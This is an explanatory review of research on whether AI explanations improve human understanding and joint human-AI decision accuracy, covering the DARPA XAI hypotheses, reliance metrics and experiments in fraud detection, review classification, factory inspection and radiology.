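# Explanations, user understanding and joint human-AI performance

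## The two hypotheses and what they claim

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. Much of the case for XAI rests on the expectation that people who get a reason along with an AI's answer will understand the system better and make better decisions with its help. This expectation contains two separate hypotheses. The first is that people perform better when they receive explanations that satisfy them. The second is that performance depends on how well users understand the AI, regardless of how they came to understand it.

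AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a test of the expectation that explanations improve decisions, which researchers ran with the financial start-up Feedzai. Fraud analysts judged which past e-commerce transactions were fraudulent, and the researchers already knew the right answers. In the baseline setting, analysts saw only a machine-learning model's prediction. In the other settings, they also saw an explanation from one of three popular methods (LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter). AIhub reports that none of the three improved the analysts' decisions over the baseline.

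An explanation is information about why an AI produced an output or how it works in general. The analysts in the baseline setting had only the AI's advice, which in some studies includes a confidence score. The researchers compared joint performance, which is how well the person and the AI do the task together, usually measured by the accuracy of the person's final decisions.

Suppose the fraud model classifies 80 of 100 transactions correctly, and an analyst follows it on 72 of those 80 and on 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. Researchers count follow rates separately for right and wrong answers, and hers are 90% and 60%. The 60% measures overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. Since a transaction is either fraudulent or not, she is correct whenever she rejects a wrong answer, so she makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions, the same as the model alone. To beat the model, she has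 to reject a larger number of wrong answers than right ones, and here she rejects eight of each. If she also beats her own unaided score, researchers call this complementary performance, which means the human and AI together do better than either alone.

The analyst also has beliefs about how the fraud model works, what it will output and where it fails. These beliefs are her mental model of it. If she holds four beliefs and three are true, the correctness of her mental model is 75%. If ten facts about the AI matter for her job and she knows three, the completeness of her mental model is 30%. Explanation satisfaction, by contrast, is how well she feels she understands the AI after receiving an explanation.

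### The model behind the hypotheses

Both hypotheses come from a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed what the agency wanted to measure: user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance and trust, with correction of the AI's errors as extra credit. The list does not give a causal order for these measures.

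That order came from the programme's psychologists. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how the work began in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems. A twelfth team, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied explanation itself. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's evaluator, then used the twelfth team's model of explanation to test what the other eleven had built, so the model shaped what the developers measured.

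Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) set out the model in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the task and the AI. Experience with the system, including the explanations it generates, refines that mental model. The refined mental model should then lead to better performance and to appropriate trust, which means relying on the AI where that is warranted and doubting it elsewhere. Explanations that are good and satisfy users enable them, "by hypothesis", to develop a good mental model.

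From this the team derived four hypotheses about performance, and it kept them, with small changes to the last two, in a revised version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). The wording of the two that matter most here is the same in both versions:

- User performance "will improve as a result of being given satisfying explanations". The hypothesis explicitly includes measures of joint performance.
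- User performance "will be a function of the qualities of their mental model", with correctness and completeness as the named examples.

The remaining two are that epistemic trust (roughly, trust in the AI as a source of knowledge) may affect performance, and that users will rely on the AI appropriately if they have been able to explore the limits of its competence.

The phrase "a function of" in the second hypothesis doesn't specify a direction, since a function can rise, fall or stay flat. Everything else in the model implies that performance rises as the user's mental model becomes more correct and more complete, and that is the version worth testing. Even this version depends a good deal on which facts count. An analyst who learns that the fraud model is an ensemble of decision trees has a more complete mental model in some sense, but it's hard to see how this would help her with the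 next transaction. Learning that the fraud model misjudges first-time customers probably would help.

In 2023, *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledged that, as a psychological or cognitive model, "this is deficient for a variety of reasons". It did not list the reasons there, but later passages suggest some. People rarely make sense of a complex system in one pass or in fixed stages. Some users are not curious about how the AI works. An explanation can also overwhelm people with detail, suppress their curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, the opposite of what the chain predicts. The team used the model mainly as a guide to what researchers should measure, and it is useful for that even if its arrows are wrong.

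### What counts as performance

Hoffman and colleagues distinguished three levels of performance. The first is performance on the primary task, such as how many images the user and the AI classify correctly or how many rescue missions succeed in a given time. The second is the user's own performance, which includes how accurately the user predicts what the AI will do in both typical and unusual cases. The third is the performance of the whole work system, meaning the people and machines together in their workplace. Efficiency is only one consideration at this level, since a system that speeds up work may make for an unhappy workplace. Researchers can also ask how easily users correct the AI, how productivity compares with current practice and whether the intended users adopt the system.

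The team added that one cannot "neatly" separate evaluating an explainable system from evaluating its user or the work system (the 2023 version has "entirely"). The fraud analysts' accuracy, for example, depends on the quality of the model's predictions, on their own skill and on how they combine the two, and a single accuracy figure mixes all three. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the same programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) likewise urged researchers to evaluate the human-machine work system, not just the AI or just its users.

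This scheme creates a problem for the second hypothesis, that mental models drive performance. It counts predicting the AI's outputs as a kind of performance, but researchers also measure users' mental models with a prediction task, in which users say what the AI will output on given cases. If researchers use the same score for both, the hypothesis becomes true by definition. They can avoid this by measuring joint performance on the decisions, and measuring mental models with a prediction task or an explanation task. In an explanation task, users describe in words or a diagram how the AI works or why it gave an output.

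The team's position on this shifted. In 2018 the team called it a "primary hypothesis" of the field that a measure of performance also measures the user's mental model, but warned readers not to take this for granted. By 2023 it described the same idea as an assumption "made in some XAI work" and said researchers should investigate it empirically. It suggested comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with each other and with an expert's.

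One reason for the caution comes from experiments in the 1980s by Berry and Broadbent, which both versions of the paper cite. People in those experiments could run a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect. The 2023 paper still allows later studies to use performance as a stand-in for mental models if the two are in line with each other in a sample of 10 to 12 participants. That seems generous for so small a sample, and a study that makes this substitution can no longer test the second hypothesis.

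### Forms of explanation and conditions of comparison

"Explanation" covers several quite different things that a user might see on the screen.

- **Feature attribution** marks how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP do this for the fraud model, and for an image the result is often a heat map. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, note that most research has concentrated on feature-based explanations.
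- **Examples** show the user cases from the training data that resemble the present one or that bring out how the AI classifies.
- **Counterfactuals** describe what would have changed the result: had the delivery address matched the billing address, the model would have passed the transaction.
- **Written rationales** give a reason in ordinary language. Gunning and Aha quote one from an image system, which labels an object a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars".

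An explanation can be local, about a single output, or global, about the system as a whole. The difference matters for both hypotheses because a local explanation may help with the current case but teach the user little that applies to the next one, whereas a global explanation can help only through the user's mental model. Adding more explanations of either kind doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns that users may fail to understand the explanations or may find them overwhelming.

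The full design for studying what an explanation contributes has three conditions: people do the task with no AI, with the AI's advice alone, and with the advice plus an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two. Comparing explained advice with no AI overstates this effect because the difference also includes the effect of the advice itself. The no-AI condition is still needed to tell whether the joint performance is complementary.

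Not all studies compare people working alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus explanations. DARPA's evaluation plan, as Gunning and Aha describe it, had conditions with explanations, without them, with partial explanations and with a conventional AI that could not explain itself, but none in which people worked alone. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study by one of the programme's teams that did include all three. Participants played a custom minigame of StarCraft II, a strategy game, first alone, then with an AI helper, then with the helper after receiving an explanation of it. The researchers recorded performance and mental models at each stage.

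### How the pieces could connect

The model of Hoffman and colleagues runs along one path from explanation to performance. Several others are possible, and more than one may operate at once:

```
explanation  →  satisfaction  →  mental model  →  joint performance
explanation  →  mental model  →  joint performance
explanation  →  satisfaction  →  joint performance
explanation  →  joint performance
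training or experience  →  mental model  →  joint performance
```

The top line is the 2018 chain. On the line below it, explanations teach people something about the AI, and whether people like them plays no part. The programme's own diagram gives this reading some support. In the version Gunning and Aha printed, satisfaction is a test that researchers apply to an explanation, and no arrow leads from it to anything else.

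Satisfaction might also affect decisions without improving anyone's understanding. An analyst who feels that she understands the fraud model may follow it more often, which improves her decisions when the model is right but worsens them when it is wrong. An explanation might also improve a decision without changing either satisfaction or the mental model. For example, a highlighted address mismatch might lead the analyst to evidence she had overlooked, so that she gets that transaction right without learning anything about the AI. Finally, people can learn where a system fails from practice or a briefing, without any explanation from the AI.

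Researchers divide an explanation's effect into an indirect effect, which comes from a change in the user's mental model, and a direct effect, which does not. Separating the two requires a mediation analysis or, better, an experiment that changes only the mental model.

A finding counts against the first hypothesis if users receive explanations that they rate as satisfying and then decide no better than users who receive only the AI's advice. The Feedzai result shows that explanations failed to help, which counts against the field's general expectation, but it bears on the hypothesis about satisfying explanations only if the analysts were satisfied. A second experiment that AIhub reports comes closer to meeting both conditions. Participants matched submitted papers to suitable reviewers, and most of those who saw highlights from explanation methods believed that the highlighted information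 was helpful, but they made statistically worse decisions. The task and the participants were stand-ins for real conference work, and believing that information is helpful is only one component of satisfaction, so the result is more a reason for doubt than a refutation.

Many studies cannot show whether explanations help users. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that many studies of explanation methods did no evaluation with users, and many relied heavily on subjective measures of satisfaction, trust and confidence. According to slides hosted by the National Academies on user studies with 12,700 participants, a task must be difficult enough for the explanation to help. A null result on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help.

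The second hypothesis would be doubtful if people with more correct and complete mental models of an AI, on points that matter for the task, did no better with it than people with poor ones. Earlier evidence was mixed. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites some work in which a proper mental model helped performance and some that found the opposite, though it concludes that mental model quality and performance correlate overall. This correlation is weak support because able and attentive people tend both to understand the AI and to do the task well. A better test changes what users know about the AI while holding its advice fixed. If their mental models improve but their decisions don't, the hypothesis fails for that task.

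Either hypothesis could hold without the other. If explanations satisfied people but taught them nothing, the first might fail while the second held. Explanations could also help case by case, through the direct effect, without changing mental models. In the StarCraft study, mental models and joint performance both improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement in either without them. The 2018 chain predicts this pattern, but the results would look much the same if the explanations had improved play directly and the players had come to understand the AI along the way.

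## What theory says an explanation can add

On a task with two options, such as fraud or no fraud, an explanation can raise joint accuracy only by changing which of the AI's answers people follow. Let a be the AI's accuracy, f_c the rate at which the user follows its correct answers and f_w the rate at which she follows its wrong ones. She follows a right answer in a share a·f_c of cases and rejects a wrong one in a share (1−a)·(1−f_w). Joint accuracy, T, is the sum:

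```
T = a·f_c + (1−a)·(1−f_w)
```

For the fraud analyst, T = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. Here are two ways in which an explanation might change her behaviour over 100 transactions:

| | f_c | f_w | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.60 | 72 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Follows everything more | 0.95 | 0.65 | 76 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Catches more errors | 0.90 | 0.45 | 72 | 11 | 0.83 |

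Accuracy rises by three points whether the analyst becomes more compliant or better at spotting errors. The gap between her two follow rates stays at 30 points in the first case and grows to 45 in the second. A study that reports only accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show that anyone understood the AI better.

If both follow rates rise by the same amount δ, T changes by (2a−1)·δ, which is positive for any AI that is right more than half the time. So when the AI is accurate, anything that makes people more willing to follow its advice can look like a helpful explanation. The effect also depends on which answers the user newly accepts. The analyst used to reject 16 answers, eight of them right. If she had accepted a random half of the 16, she would have gained four correct decisions and lost four, and her accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

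An overall follow rate is even less informative than accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and whose advice people follow equally often. Joint accuracy could then be anything from 33.3%, if people reject only right answers, to 100%, if they reject only wrong ones. For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends scoring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. Scoring only the responses to incorrect outputs can also mislead. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants who did better on five trials with misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 trials with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them may have distrusted all of the AI's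 advice.

Even separate follow rates measure agreement, which is not always reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the user's initial answer already matches the AI's. They can avoid this problem by asking for the user's answer before showing the advice, though this makes the task less natural.

### Room to beat the AI

Subtracting a from both sides of the formula gives the margin by which the user and the AI together beat the AI alone:

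```
T − a = (1−a)·(1−f_w) − a·(1−f_c)
```

The first term is the errors the user catches, and the second is the right answers she rejects. She beats the AI only if (1−a)·(1−f_w) > a·(1−f_c), or equivalently if (1−f_w)/(1−f_c) > a/(1−a). If the AI is right 80% of the time, she must reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right ones. The analyst started at exactly four times (40% against 10%), so she only matched the model. The ratio must exceed 19 when the AI's accuracy is 95%, and 99 when it is 99%.

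The margin is largest, at 1−a, when she follows every right answer and no wrong one. She can therefore beat an AI that is 80% accurate by at most 20 points, one that is 95% accurate by five points and one that is 99% accurate by one point. This limit applies to her margin over the AI, not to the benefit of adding an explanation to its advice. That benefit can exceed 1−a if people who get the advice without an explanation reject too many right answers, but simply using the AI's answers would then have achieved much of the same gain.

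To get any of this margin, the user needs to know something that separates the AI's errors from its successes. Suppose the fraud model is right on 77 of 90 transactions by returning customers but on 3 of 10 by first-time customers. An analyst who knows this and reverses the model's answers for first-time customers makes 77 + 7 = 84 correct decisions without seeing any explanations. Now suppose the model is right on 74 of the 90 and 6 of the 10. It is still weaker on first-time customers, but reversing its answers for them would give her 74 + 4 = 78 correct decisions, fewer than the model's 80. To gain from knowing about this weakness, she has to judge first-time customers better than the model does.

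Donahue and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2022. According to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), their results show that complementary performance is impossible if the error rates of the human and the algorithm are the same across all types of case, or if one of them does at least as well as the other on every type. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that gains depend on how human and AI errors correlate, and that current models do not naturally meet its conditions for complementarity on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's had limited effect.

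*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) goes further and claims that two near-perfect agents can improve on each other only if their errors are almost uncorrelated. This claim needs some caution because the paper's figures seem inconsistent. It puts the highest workable correlation at 0.8 for two agents with 80% accuracy and says the limit tightens as accuracy rises, so the limit for two agents with 75% accuracy should be above 0.8. Yet in one of its examples, two radiologists with 75% accuracy probably fail at a correlation of 0.80. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on this claim, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch.

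### The ideal reasoner

Whether an explanation can help a user tell good answers from bad ones depends partly on the information in it, and decision theory has a standard way of valuing information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from an ideal reasoner. She knows how often each combination of evidence and truth occurs, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of some evidence V is the difference between how well she does with it and how well she does without it:

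```
R(V) = average over v of [ max over d of E( u(d,s) | v ) ]
R(∅) = max over d of E( u(d,s) )
value of V = R(V) − R(∅)
```

Here d is the decision, s the true state of the world, u the payoff and v the evidence in a particular case. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, while no biopsy is worth 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease. The ideal reasoner has to treat all patients alike if she has no evidence about individuals, but with that evidence she orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds 50%. Guo and colleagues estimated from hospital records and chest X-rays that the evidence raises her payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what she gets without it.

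Now suppose she already has the patient's data x and the model's prediction ŷ, and someone adds an explanation z. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute z from x and ŷ, so z can't tell her anything further about the patient:

```
P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)
```

Her beliefs, decision and payoff stay the same. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem of Blackwell's that processing a signal cannot make it more informative. By the same reasoning, the AI's prediction also has no value to the ideal reasoner if she has all the model's inputs.

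That last result shows how different she is from any real analyst. She is useful as an upper limit because nobody with the same evidence can do better on average. The premises of the proof also show where an explanation might help a real person. One premise is that the user sees all the inputs. If the fraud model uses a card's history at other shops and the analyst's screen doesn't show it, an explanation that mentions three refused payments last week gives the analyst new evidence. Another premise is that the user knows how the evidence relates to the truth, but a new analyst may not know that mismatched addresses are associated with fraud. The proof also assumes that thinking takes no time or effort.

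Guo and colleagues describe how explanations can help people who fall short of the ideal. Someone who skims the record takes in the evidence imprecisely, and highlights can make the important parts easier to use. Someone with sound beliefs may still choose erratically under time pressure, and an explanation may help her judge how likely the prediction is to be right and when to rely on it. But a person who doesn't know how the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth has no basis for judging an explanation, so she would benefit only if it directly contained information about the truth, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

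### What the benchmark reveals about real users

Because the ideal reasoner sets an upper limit, researchers can estimate whether explanations could help before testing them. They collect people's decisions without explanations, work out how well an ideal reasoner could do from those decisions alone, and compare this with how well she could do from the full evidence. If the difference is small, people already use most of the useful information in the evidence, so explanations can add little.

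Guo and colleagues (2025) applied this to two older experiments. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heat maps that highlighted important words raised their accuracy by ten points (95% interval 7 to 13), similar examples raised it by eight, and heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by seven (3 to 10). The intervals for the two kinds of heat map overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, so most of the benefit of the real heat maps may not have come from their content.

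Greater compliance is a likely reason. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI in this study consistently outperformed the participants, and that people accepted its answers more often when the answers came with random heat maps than when shown alone. This resembles the case of the analyst who follows all of the AI's advice more often.

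In the other experiment, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, participants judged the sentiment of product reviews. The effect of explanations on accuracy ranged from a two-point loss to a one-point gain. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost nothing that participants' own decisions had not already captured, and concluded that their method would have predicted the null result. They reached this conclusion after the results were known, so it supports their method less than a forecast would have. Their estimates also depend on how they group similar texts or images, and in the biopsy example a rule applied to radiology reports stood in for doctors' decisions.

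The 2024 framework divides the gap between the user's performance and the benchmark into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely when the user and the AI disagree. Discrimination loss comes from following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Suppose the analyst and the model disagree on 20 transactions, the model is right on 12 of them, and the records contain enough information to tell which 12. If she follows the model 12 times, she has no reliance loss. But if the model is right in only eight of those cases, she gets eight transactions right by following it and four by keeping her own answer. That makes 12 of 20, the same as if she had always followed the model. All eight errors are discrimination loss, and telling her to trust the model more or less would not fix them.

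Let R be the ideal reasoner's score, R_m the best score possible at the user's actual follow rate, B the user's own score, and Δ the gap between R and the score of the human or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Reliance loss is (R − R_m)/Δ and discrimination loss is (R_m − B)/Δ. Guo and colleagues (2024) calculated both for another part of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. The original paper had suggested that explanations didn't help because of overreliance. Participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, which explanations did not significantly reduce.

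The framework assumes that users form their own answer, consult the AI and then pick one of the two, which doesn't fit tasks such as estimating a price. Its main estimates also tend to inflate discrimination loss. They treat each text as unique evidence, so the ideal reasoner can learn the answer to each one and fit the data too closely. The researchers repeated the analysis with similar texts grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

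Discrimination is also hard to infer from the overreliance rate, f_w. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, but f_w counts that as overreliance. Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate when the user follows her own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right given what she can know at the time. This is a better standard for judging a person, but it is harder to measure because it requires estimating how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in every case.

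### What the user has to bring

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) use a different argument to reach a related limit in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They distinguish understanding the task (which transactions are fraudulent), understanding the model (which ones it will flag) and understanding its errors (where the two differ). They prove that an explanation computed from the model alone can help people understand the model when its prediction is hidden. Once people see the prediction, such an explanation can improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors only if they have some intuitions about the task.

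They illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic without knowing any human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string with sports, but not whether the association is correct, so it has no reason to overrule the model.

A user could learn to predict every output of the AI and still decide no better, because she already sees the output as advice. This is a problem for a simple version of the hypothesis that performance depends on users' mental models of the AI. When the AI's answer is on the screen, the useful part of a mental model is knowing where the AI fails.

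The proof assumes that the explanation reflects the model rather than the truth, that the prediction is the best the model can offer, and that the person has no intuitions about the task. Its conclusion about errors looks slightly too strong, because Chen and colleagues take the whole model as given, while a real user sees only a label. A faint heat map might show that a case was close, and the model is wrong more often on close cases, so even a person with no intuitions could learn something about errors if she knew what faintness meant. She still couldn't make better decisions, because even an answer with a 55% chance of being right is the best available to someone with no view of her own.

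Most users do have views, and Chen and colleagues describe two ways these views can make an explanation useful. Users may recognise that the model used something irrelevant, or that it used a relevant factor in the wrong direction. But intuition can also mislead them. In the hotel study, the word "Chicago" did indicate a fake review, because crowdworkers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels and tended to leave out specific details such as the street. A reader who dismissed the word as irrelevant would have rejected correct answers. The explanation could still have taught her something about fake reviews, but only if she trusted it over her intuition.

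To see how intuitions affect agreement with an AI, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to use a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. Some participants saw the two labelled only as "feature A" and "feature B". They agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, against 54.3% for those who saw the real labels. Among participants who expected education to matter more than age, agreement was 90.7% when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. The AI's predictions were the same in both cases, so the seven-point difference is an effect of the explanation. However, the AI was synthetic and the outcome was agreement, so the experiment shows that people use intuitions to judge explanations but not that they judge well. Chen and colleagues note that it does not directly validate their theorems.

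### Explanations that let users check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose a user asks an AI whether any path leads through a maze. If the AI only says yes, she has to solve the maze herself to check the answer. If it also draws the path, she can check by following the line. The path is computed from a maze she can already see, so it adds no information for an ideal reasoner, but it saves her the search. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is quick to check although it may be very slow to find.

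Perfect checking means f_c = 1 and f_w = 0, which makes T = 1 on a two-option task. With more options, a user who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. If h is the user's accuracy alone, and it is the same on the cases the AI gets wrong, then T = a + (1−a)·h. Fok and Weld give an example with 1,000 possible answers and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. A person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, and one who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. Both do better than the AI and better than they would alone, and the AI's low accuracy doesn't hurt them because they catch every error.

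Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. An AI can highlight glowing phrases in a film review even though the reviewer goes on to pan the film, so a wrong answer comes with a plausible reason. The AI can also be right for a bad reason, and an attentive user may then reject its answer. Some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, have no answer to check at the time. Even in the maze, a user can confirm an answer but not rule one out, since an invalid path doesn't prove that no valid one exists.

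As evidence, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, including mazes and trivia questions, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three they also did so when the AI gave advice without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. This clean split is suspicious because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differed along with the explanations. People can check answers to mazes and trivia questions but not predictions of reoffending or income, so differences between the tasks might account for much of the pattern.

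Guo and colleagues (2025) reject the claim that verification is necessary. They argue that an explanation can be useful through its correlation with the prediction and the inputs, even if it doesn't reveal the right answer. Telling a user that the model is generally unreliable doesn't verify any answer, but it may lead her to rely on better information of her own. This objection seems right, because to beat the AI, users only need to reject wrong answers sufficiently more often than right ones, and a hint can help them do that. Fok and Weld's own paper gives an example, in which a lung cancer model's explanation highlights something outside the lung. The highlight doesn't settle whether the patient has cancer, but it is a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Verification is better understood as the most dependable way for an explanation to help, not the only way.

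Fok and Weld also restrict their argument to single, isolated decisions, and accept that explanations that accurately reflect a model may help people learn its capabilities over time. That knowledge can help even when no explanation is shown. In their example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, where experienced photographers often override it.

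## Experiments that add explanations to AI advice

By 2021, several studies had found that people made better decisions with explained AI advice than on their own. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) listed eight of these studies and pointed out that in all of them the AI would have done even better alone. In one of the eight, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, the benefit could come entirely from people following its advice more often.

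### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which copying the AI would help people little or not at all. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers picked items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilots, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. About 100 people completed each condition. They learned after each review whether they were right, and they could earn an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

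One group worked alone. The baseline group saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. The other groups saw these and an explanation, which for the reviews consisted of highlighted text:

- **One-sided** explanations highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer.
- **Two-sided** explanations also highlighted, in another colour, the words that pointed the other way.
- **Adaptive** explanations were one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it wasn't.

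LIME chose the words in most of these conditions. In one adaptive condition, a researcher picked the phrases by hand to see what better explanations might achieve. The LSAT groups read short arguments that a researcher wrote with the help of a test-preparation book. These arguments supported the AI's answer, its top two answers, or whichever of these the adaptive rule selected.

People who saw only the AI's confidence score already had a good clue to where it would fail, so this baseline was hard for explanations to improve on. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident.

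Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence on the beer reviews, the book reviews or the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with a one-sided explanation as well. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% interval for the explanation's effect of roughly −2.5 to +0.6 points, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. Hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's. Performance was complementary on all three tasks in every condition with AI help, including when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Guo and colleagues later traced the lack of benefit from explanations to their containing almost no information that people weren't already using.

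On the beer reviews and the LSAT, one-sided explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so people were following the AI more in both cases. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's errors there, so participants may have learned to discount its advice. But each set of reviews had only eight AI errors, so one or two unusual reviews could produce a difference like this.

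Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so people who disagreed with it indiscriminately on those reviews would reject more right answers than wrong ones. To improve accuracy, they had to disagree mainly on the seven reviews it got wrong.

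### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that explanations helped in two preregistered experiments with people doing tasks like those in their jobs. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All saw a reference picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of areas the AI flagged as possibly defective. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion, again with either the AI's score alone or the score and a heat map.

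Because defects and lesions were rare, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on abnormal ones. Someone who labels every image normal scores 50%.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heat map | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
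| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The gains of 7.7 and 4.7 points in balanced accuracy are both statistically significant, but they came about differently. The factory workers followed more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, which is what a helpful explanation should achieve. The radiologists followed more of both, and the gap between the two rates grew only from 30 to 33 points. They improved because they raised fewer false alarms with the heat map, though they found no more lesions, and most of that improvement seems to reflect a greater willingness to follow an AI that was usually right.

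The AI's scores imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so each follow rate for wrong answers is based on just five images. The factory result might be quite different with five other errors.

Whether the radiologists with heat maps did better than the AI also depends on the measure. Based on their follow rates, the formula for joint accuracy implies that radiologists were right on about 71% of the X-rays with the score alone and 79% with the heat map, while the AI alone was right on 90%. On balanced accuracy, the radiologists with heat maps did slightly better than the AI because they found 90% of the lesions and it found 71%. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so neither can show complementary performance.

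One reason heat maps helped here, when highlighted words had not helped on the reviews, is that people had more room to improve. Those who saw only the score did worse than the AI in both experiments, and the factory workers could have gained seven points by rejecting every board that scored below 90, the level at which the instructions warned of a likely defect. Nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. The reviewers in the earlier experiment already did better than the AI before they saw an explanation.

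The explanations also differed in how easily people could check them. A worker can compare the marked spot with the reference picture and see whether a component is missing, which is close to the verification that Fok and Weld describe. A highlighted word of praise doesn't show whether a whole review is positive. Radiologists had no picture of the same chest without a lesion to compare with, which may be why their heat maps were less helpful for noticing the AI's errors.

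Expertise explains little of the factory result, although Senoner and colleagues stress that their participants were experts. When they repeated the task with untrained crowd workers, the heat map still added 6.3 points. It also didn't slow participants down. Factory workers spent about five seconds on each image with or without it, and radiologists spent about ten.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) proposes a more general account of when people check AI advice. It argues that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with the task against those of relying on the AI, and they ignore an explanation if reading it isn't worth the effort. In five studies with 731 participants, people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Overreliance depended on how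 hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money people could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these settings.

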